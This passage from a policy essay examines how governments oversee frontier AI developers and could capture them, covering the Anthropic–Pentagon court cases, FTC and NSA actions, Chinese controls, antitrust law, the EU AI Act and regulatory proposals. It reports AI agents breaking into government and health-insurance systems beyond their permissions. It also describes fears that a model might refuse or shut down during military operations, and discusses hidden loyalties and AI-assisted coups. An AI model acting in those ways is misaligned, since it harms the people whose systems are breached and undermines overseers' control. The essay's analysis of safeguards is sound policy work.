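On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 to 1. According to the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. It found that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to doubt that Claude would work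 when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

The two courts also interpreted some of the same events differently. In Lin's account, the refusals in the record involved a civilian health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. On free speech, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more AI regulation.

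On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

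Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes the best case for its position. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) acknowledges that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. But if one developer had a much better model than its rivals, its contract terms could become military policy without any vote.

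It is a weaker reason for calling the supplier a security threat. Both rulings let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, so the dispute is over what else it may do to a company that refuses its demands. The appeals ruling also lets it bar its contractors from using that company's products in Pentagon work. A president who wanted a developer's help with surveillance of Americans could threaten it with much larger losses than a canceled contract would cause. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

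### What other developers did

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but said its contract and technical safeguards would prevent the models from being used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard a few days earlier.

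Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined another.

The Pentagon needed only one willing developer and quickly found one, so Anthropic's refusal didn't prevent the military from getting advanced AI. It did force the government to defend its demands in public and in court. OpenAI's decision doesn't necessarily mean it would help with illegal surveillance, but a developer that relies on the law to limit surveillance gives less protection if a ruler can change the law or choose who interprets it.

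### Telling oversight from pressure

An investigation can protect the public and punish a critic at the same time, so asking whether officials have a legitimate reason isn't enough. Lin applied a stricter standard to retaliation claims. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for an action, the government must prove that it would have taken that action anyway, not just that it could have.

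Two questions turn this into a practical test:

- If the company fixed the problem but kept criticizing the government, would officials stop?
- If the company stopped criticizing the government but left the problem alone, would officials continue?

If the answer to both is yes, the action is probably oversight. Nobody can observe these alternatives directly, but oversight is more likely if officials treat rivals with the same problem alike, have evidence that predates any quarrel, and seek remedies that match the harm.

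The supply-chain designation does badly on this test. Other developers' models had the same technical weakness, and Lin found no documented concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Hegseth also offered to drop the threat if the company signed the contract, even though signing would not have made secret changes to the model easier to detect. The Pentagon could reply that refusing to sign was itself evidence of the problem. That might justify replacing Claude, but not trying to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

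In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

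*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites. OpenAI hadn't noticed the intrusions until outside researchers discovered them. The intrusions were grounds for an investigation, and the FTC sent demands to several companies, including OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, had donated heavily to a pro-Trump committee. This suggests that the government was exercising oversight.

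There are also reasons to be cautious about the FTC's AI inquiry. It began while the administration was fighting Anthropic in court, and Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That August, a federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from the advocacy group Media Matters, finding that the demand was probably retaliatory. The AI inquiry would look much more like pressure if the agency dropped its case against a company that had made a political concession, or if it demanded changes to how a model discusses the president.

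### The cryptography request

Officials can also make requests without issuing orders. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The NSA wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their AI had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

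On December 5 the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). In it they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The NSA has a legitimate reason for its request, because publishing a method of breaking widely used encryption could endanger banking and private communications before anyone could replace it. But the agency also collects intelligence by breaking codes. If only its staff and a small group of researchers knew of a weakness, the government would have a form of exclusive access and could exploit the weakness while everyone else remained exposed. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because people in other countries and companies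 could make the same discoveries.

An informal request gives outsiders little to challenge. Without an order, a court may have nothing to review, and the public may never learn of the request unless somebody tells a journalist. In 1978, by contrast, the NSA had a secrecy order imposed on a computer scientist's patent application for an encryption device. The inventor could object because he had received a formal document, and public protest led the government to withdraw the order within weeks.

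### The companies' influence over the state

The US government depends on the companies partly because it finds their technology hard to replace. Trump's order allowed up to six months to phase out Anthropic's products, and his administration continued to work with the company after calling it a threat. The Northern District of California cites news reports from April 2026 that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos. Procurement laws favor competition, and losing bidders can protest, but agencies have no second supplier to choose if only one company has the necessary model.

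Officials also rely on developers for information. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into an Australian health insurance portal, but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, according to Görgen. Agencies can hire independent experts, and legislatures can require companies to report incidents, but the companies will usually know first.

Lobbying gives executives another way to influence policy. Görgen reports that Amodei dined alone with Trump on September 27, 2026, and the next day brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. The Constitution protects the right to lobby, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires reports on spending and issues, but not a record of what a chief executive tells the president at a private dinner. Rival companies and citizens can lobby against a proposal only if they learn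 of it in time.

Federal contractors can't donate to federal candidates, parties or political committees, but their executives can donate their own money. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. He also backed Leading the Future, a network of committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI and raised over $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favor more AI safeguards. The Federal Election Commission enforces campaign finance rules, though its members often deadlock. Voters and opponents can object to donations that are disclosed.

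Such donations can be a way to buy influence or a form of insurance, like some German companies' payments to the Nazis before 1933. Rivalry between AI developers makes it harder for the industry to control a government, but it also lets a president reward one company at another's expense.

People who move between companies and government bring expertise that agencies need, but they may also bring loyalties to those companies. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit that advises it on technology. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, had joined OpenAI's board a year earlier. Federal law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their own finances and limits some lobbying after they leave. But the White House can grant waivers, as it did for David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI. Inspectors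 general and Congress can investigate conflicts of interest, but outsiders usually can't sue to stop an appointment.

### China's control over AI companies

The Chinese Communist Party has more ways to control developers, and companies have fewer ways to resist. Some of its powers are formal:

- **Approval of models.** Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their output must uphold "core socialist values." A 2024 technical standard told developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and to check that it refused at least 95 percent of those tested.
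- **Golden shares.** In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance develops the Doubao models as well as social media apps.
- **Party organizations.** The party's constitution calls for a party organization in any company with at least three members, and company law requires firms to support its activities.
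- **Intelligence work.** A 2017 law requires organizations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence services.

Chinese officials also give instructions that don't appear in any law. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Later that year, the internet regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. The chip order may have helped China's chipmakers, but it shows the state can ask several rival companies to act against their immediate commercial interests.

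The best-known warning to Chinese technology companies came in November 2020, when regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. The regulators had a serious concern, since Ant arranged huge amounts of lending while risking little of its own money. But Ma largely disappeared from public view for months, and the timing led other executives to conclude that public criticism was dangerous.

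Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies, but the Communist Party supervises the courts, and companies cannot challenge the party's own instructions in the same way. Large technology firms there rarely contest regulators' decisions in public. In the United States, Anthropic was able to get a federal judge to examine officials' emails, find their explanation unconvincing and rule against them. Even the appeals court that sided with the Pentagon published its reasons and a dissent.

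Competition has not made Chinese developers politically independent. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete fiercely for users and release models of similar ability, but the Chinese Communist Party can give orders to all of them. If American presidents could punish developers without justifying it in court, having several companies at the frontier would offer much less protection against authoritarian capture.

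## Laws and institutions that could keep oversight working

After the Enabling Act, Hitler could rewrite any statute that stood in his way, so a safeguard that restrains an ordinary politician may fail against a ruler with his powers. A remedy for authoritarian capture must therefore block a mechanism that a ruler or executive would actually use. Somebody must be able to enforce it, and the person it restrains must be unable to remove it.

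### Antitrust law and the German example

The Clayton Act of 1914 banned mergers that would substantially reduce competition, but companies could avoid the ban by buying a rival's assets instead of its shares. The Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950 closed that loophole. As Crane explains, it also removed wording that seemed to limit the ban to mergers between direct competitors, so the law clearly covered a company's purchase of its supplier or of a firm in an unrelated business. And it let the government act early against a trend toward concentration.

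Both main sponsors used Germany as a warning. Representative Emanuel Celler read to Congress from a report to a former Army secretary that said Germany's monopolies "brought Hitler to power." Most historians now reject that claim. The report also argued that concentrated industry makes it easier for a war-minded government to mobilize, a claim with much better support. Crane cites the legal scholar Robert Lande, who doubted that Congress feared imminent fascism and thought it wanted to curb concentration for many social and political reasons.

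For about 25 years, officials and judges enforced the act strictly. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had 7.5 percent of the city's grocery sales. Such a merger can raise the HHI by at most 28 points, but the 2023 merger guidelines generally presume harm only when a merger adds more than 100. From the late 1970s, enforcement became much more lenient under the influence of the Chicago School, whose members judged mergers mainly by their effects on prices and efficiency.

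Crane doubts that protecting democracy requires a major change in enforcement, because most of the conduct that concentrated German industry would be illegal today. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, quotes his conclusion that even a law concerned only with consumer welfare would have prevented IG Farben's dominance.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that this standard is too narrow because it ignores how concentrated wealth affects politics. He wants the authorities to block more large mergers and break up dominant companies. He also warns that an economy that serves only a few people drives others toward extreme nationalists. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the FTC, argued in 1979 that antitrust law should take account of political dangers as well as economic ones.

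Crane is right about IG Farben, and Wu's concern about resentment has some support from prewar Japan. But neither argument shows what the law should do about a company that becomes dominant without a merger or a cartel, which is the more likely problem in AI.

### Breaking up companies that grew on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier by raising money, hiring researchers and renting computers, so a ban on mergers would not have stopped them. The Sherman Act of 1890 applies to single companies, but in 1966 the Supreme Court distinguished illegal monopolization from growth due to a better product, business skill or luck. The government would have to prove that a developer had monopoly power and had kept it by improperly excluding rivals. Even proving monopoly power would be difficult with three developers within months of each other.

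The US government could make more use of merger law by challenging cloud companies' stakes in the AI developers they supply. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied the Clayton Act to du Pont's 23 percent stake in General Motors, even though du Pont had bought it about 40 years earlier. If similar arguments succeeded against cloud companies, a ruler would find it harder to influence several developers through one investor. But such investments helped Anthropic compete with Google and OpenAI, so banning them could leave fewer developers.

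An AI developer would be easier to break up than a chemical company in one respect, because each successor could take a full copy of the same model. But the copies would share any hidden loyalty, and the successors would have to divide the computing power. If the government had split OpenAI in half at the end of 2025, each half would have had the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s, less than Meta had. The concentration of computing power among the five leading American developers, as measured by the HHI, would have fallen from about 2,220 to 1,810. If neither half could then have trained a frontier model, Google and Anthropic would have faced less competition at the frontier despite the lower HHI.

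Antitrust law has several enforcers, so a president who wanted to protect a friendly developer could not stop them all. The president has great influence over the Justice Department and the FTC, but states and private companies can also sue, and the Supreme Court held in 1990 that judges may order a breakup in those suits. The Defense Production Act offers a partial way around antitrust enforcement, because it lets the president sponsor agreements among rivals for national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims.

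Safety could become another reason for antitrust exemptions. If rivals agreed to slow AI development, they would be limiting output together, as cartels do. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Congress had already drafted an antitrust bill requested by the developers, but the House was about to vote on electricity costs instead. Görgen writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents.

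An industry safety body could make AI safer, but if it could discipline its member companies, a ruler who took control of it would gain influence over all of them at once. The Nazis took over German cartels for the same reason. Any antitrust exemption should therefore cover only cooperation on safety, require the companies to publish their agreements, and expire unless Congress renews it.

### Rules for AI and the people who use it

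Forethought recommends safeguards that target three risks more directly than antitrust law does: AI workforces loyal to individual leaders, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to advanced AI. Antitrust law cannot, for example, stop a president from filling government departments with obedient AI.

| Safeguard | What it could block | Who enforces it | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
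| Several suppliers of military AI | One developer controlling the armed forces | Procurement officials and Congress | The president, unless a statute requires it |
| Wide access to capable models | Exclusive access | Regulators and competing developers | Developers or the government, except for copies already downloaded |
| Published rules of model behavior | AI helping someone seize power | The developer and outside testers | The developer, perhaps under pressure from a customer |
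| Outside audits | Hidden loyalties | Auditors and those who receive their reports | Whoever hires the auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret misuse | Courts and labor officials | The legislature |
| Technical staff for legislatures and courts | Dependence on companies for information | Legislators and judges | The legislature |

Buying military AI from several suppliers offers limited protection against a coup. Davidson thinks control of 10 percent of an army's AI systems could be enough for one. If so, an army would need at least 11 equal suppliers to keep a single compromised developer below that share, and there are not that many frontier developers. Forethought therefore also recommends that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Several suppliers also do little to restrain a defense secretary, who can replace a company that refuses an order, as the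 Pentagon replaced Anthropic.

A law could require developers to give legislatures, courts and independent researchers access to the same models as the president, at the same time. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha describes a related proposal by Amodei to give citizens a right to use AI when they deal with the state. Amodei would also restrict data brokers and the domestic use of autonomous weapons.

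Open-weight models are the hardest safeguard to remove once users have downloaded them. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations called for wider use of such models, and more than 270 had signed on by August 3, according to *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). But users can also remove the restrictions that keep these models from helping with an attack.

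Developers can publish rules for what a model must refuse to do. Forethought wants these rules to forbid help with coups and to stop AI systems that do research from building hidden loyalties into other models. A rule that a model must obey the law would not be enough, because after March 1933 an AI system that followed German law would have carried out Hitler's decrees. The rules would also have to name specific acts, such as canceling an election or defying a court. They should appear in government contracts too, although the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" shows how a powerful customer can try to remove them.

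Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would need to examine a model's training data and training code as well as its answers. Forethought also recommends that security systems restrict senior executives, who might otherwise change a model after the audit. An auditor who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to report a serious problem, so the results should go to several bodies that do not answer to the same person.

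California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only those who work on the most serious risks. A president cannot repeal a state law, though Congress could override it. The protection would become less useful if AI replaced most of the people who could notice misuse.

Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. No president could have closed the office alone. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson has since dismissed the proposals in a House task force's AI report as "rendered obsolete." A permanent staff could have kept those proposals up to date. Courts need similar help, and federal judges may already appoint their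 own experts, who could test claims such as the Pentagon's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, but argues that nobody could unilaterally remove government oversight or contract terms that the software enforces. This argument is too optimistic about oversight by agencies whose heads the president can dismiss. It is more convincing about software limits, as long as the government does not have a copy of the model that it can retrain.

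### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has the strongest general powers over frontier developers of any democratic government. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $65 billion could be fined up to about $2 billion. Companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

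The duty to report incidents has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty depends on how the law defines a serious incident. The definition focuses on outcomes such as deaths or major damage, so a developer might not have to report an AI agent that broke into a computer system but caused no lasting harm. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. It has not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about the break-in at the Australian health portal.

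The European Commission does well on removability because neither an American president nor a European prime minister such as Orbán can dismiss its officials. But the EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a ruler who built loyal military AI could avoid it. The act also does not regulate how American agencies use AI domestically. It is more useful for finding problems in commercial models before a government adopts them.

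### The White House commitments

The United States has no comparable federal law. Instead, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signers as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, assign staff to prevent unintended hacking by their models, and hire an independent outside auditor. A committee of each company's board would review the results.

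Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding," but it has no enforcement mechanism, and no public authority receives the audits. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the industry and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

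Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. It may well prevent accidents, since outside auditors can find weaknesses that a company has missed, but it offers little protection against the people who run the companies. Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to review its audits. A company can also keep its directors uninformed, as IG Farben did in the late 1930s.

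The accord does even less to restrain a president. Because it sets no legal limits on the person who oversees it, companies might feel pressure to accept requests that have nothing to do with safety. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. A statute could define the overseer's powers and let companies object in court.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

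Amodei had been asking for stricter rules for months. In June he called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a federal law with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
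- They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The law would provide for slowing progress at the frontier.

The waiting period is the part most relevant to a company that pulls far ahead by automating its research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. If waiting were the only delay, a developer could build on its own work about four times a year with a 90-day wait and 26 times with a 14-day wait. A three-month lead would then amount to about one generation of models under the longer wait and more than six under the shorter one. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower. The wait would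 apply only to AI research, so an executive could still use the new model for political strategy in the meantime, though evaluators inside the company might notice.

Many critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks wrote in October that Anthropic had drafted a safety bill that would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley." The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier models, and Sacks has a point about this threshold. An H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would reach it in about 7 million hours, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter. A threshold that rose with the frontier would be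 less likely to burden startups.

Critics on the left instead question how much say AI companies should have in their own regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Scott warns that if government manages the pace of development, a few companies could become indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules.

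Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his support for regulation had led to such accusations. A company seeking protection would be unlikely to make some of his proposals. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Both proposals would expose Anthropic to enforcers it could not easily influence. A president could not cancel a private lawsuit, though damages would be of little use after a successful coup.

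Only the leading developers may know enough to judge what pace of AI development is too fast. If officials rely on them to set limits, the companies could choose ones that suit their own plans. Publishing the evidence behind the limits and letting rivals, states and independent researchers challenge it would reduce this risk.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a cold reception outside Anthropic. Some critics think they are too weak. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating a slowdown with China, because making the most advanced AI safe could take many years.

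### A ban on superintelligence and the lesson of decartelization

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

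If everyone obeyed a ban on superintelligent AI, nobody could have exclusive access to it. The ban would protect against a ruler only if it also applied to the government's own laboratories and contractors. Enforcement would largely depend on a new department whose head the president would choose. A president could reward or punish developers without changing the law, by interpreting the precursor traits loosely for supporters and strictly for critics.

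The Decartelization Branch shows how such a department could fail even under a president with no wish to abuse it. The branch was supposed to promote democracy, but its mission statement also committed it to coordinating with the military government's plans for industrial output, reparations and the destruction of Germany's capacity for war. Crane thinks these contradictory aims eventually doomed it, and Stedman gave disagreement about its purpose as one of four reasons for its failure. General Clay could reject the branch's proposals, so he didn't need to repeal its law.

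An AI department could face the same problem if its leaders also had to promote American companies, compete with China and supply the military. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute without a specific statute, so the institute had little protection from a change of priorities. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

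Congress could make a new agency harder to redirect by giving it one main purpose and a duty to act when a developer crosses a defined line. If the agency did nothing, states or citizens could ask a court to enforce that duty. Separate legal status can also help. Japan's Fair Trade Commission, which had that status, survived staff cuts and could still challenge oil companies that another ministry supported.

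### When the overseer becomes the danger

The more power an agency has, the more a company or ruler can gain by capturing it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became U.S. attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he thought it could satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

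This can easily happen when a government needs an industry's expertise, as the Allies did when they broke up IG Farben. AI regulators will need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the developers or hope to. Waiting periods before officials can join a company they regulated would help, but a ban on hiring anyone from the industry would leave regulators with too little expertise.

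Once an agency can punish companies, the greater danger is that a ruler will use it against them, as happened to media owners in Turkey. Evaluators with the same kind of access as employees could also become informers for a president, much as party organizations inside Chinese companies can serve the Communist Party. Independent organizations should therefore employ the evaluators, and the law should limit what evaluators may tell the government.

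Because a ruler could misuse an oversight agency, its powers should be divided, but the agency should still exist. Without public oversight, executives would answer mainly to boards that some of them control. The power to inspect a model and report on it is relatively safe, because a ruler can do little with a report that Congress and the public can also read. The power to block a model is more dangerous, and its use should require prompt court review. The power to tell developers what values to train into their models would be the most dangerous, since a ruler could use it to demand loyalty.

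Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support such limits, because they can't be sure who will control AI in the future. American politics may soon test this. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Trump, who opposes federal AI legislation, will still be president, so any bill will need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Each party has reason to worry about what the other could do with a powerful AI agency, so they may find it easier to agree on rules that restrain the agency as well as the companies.
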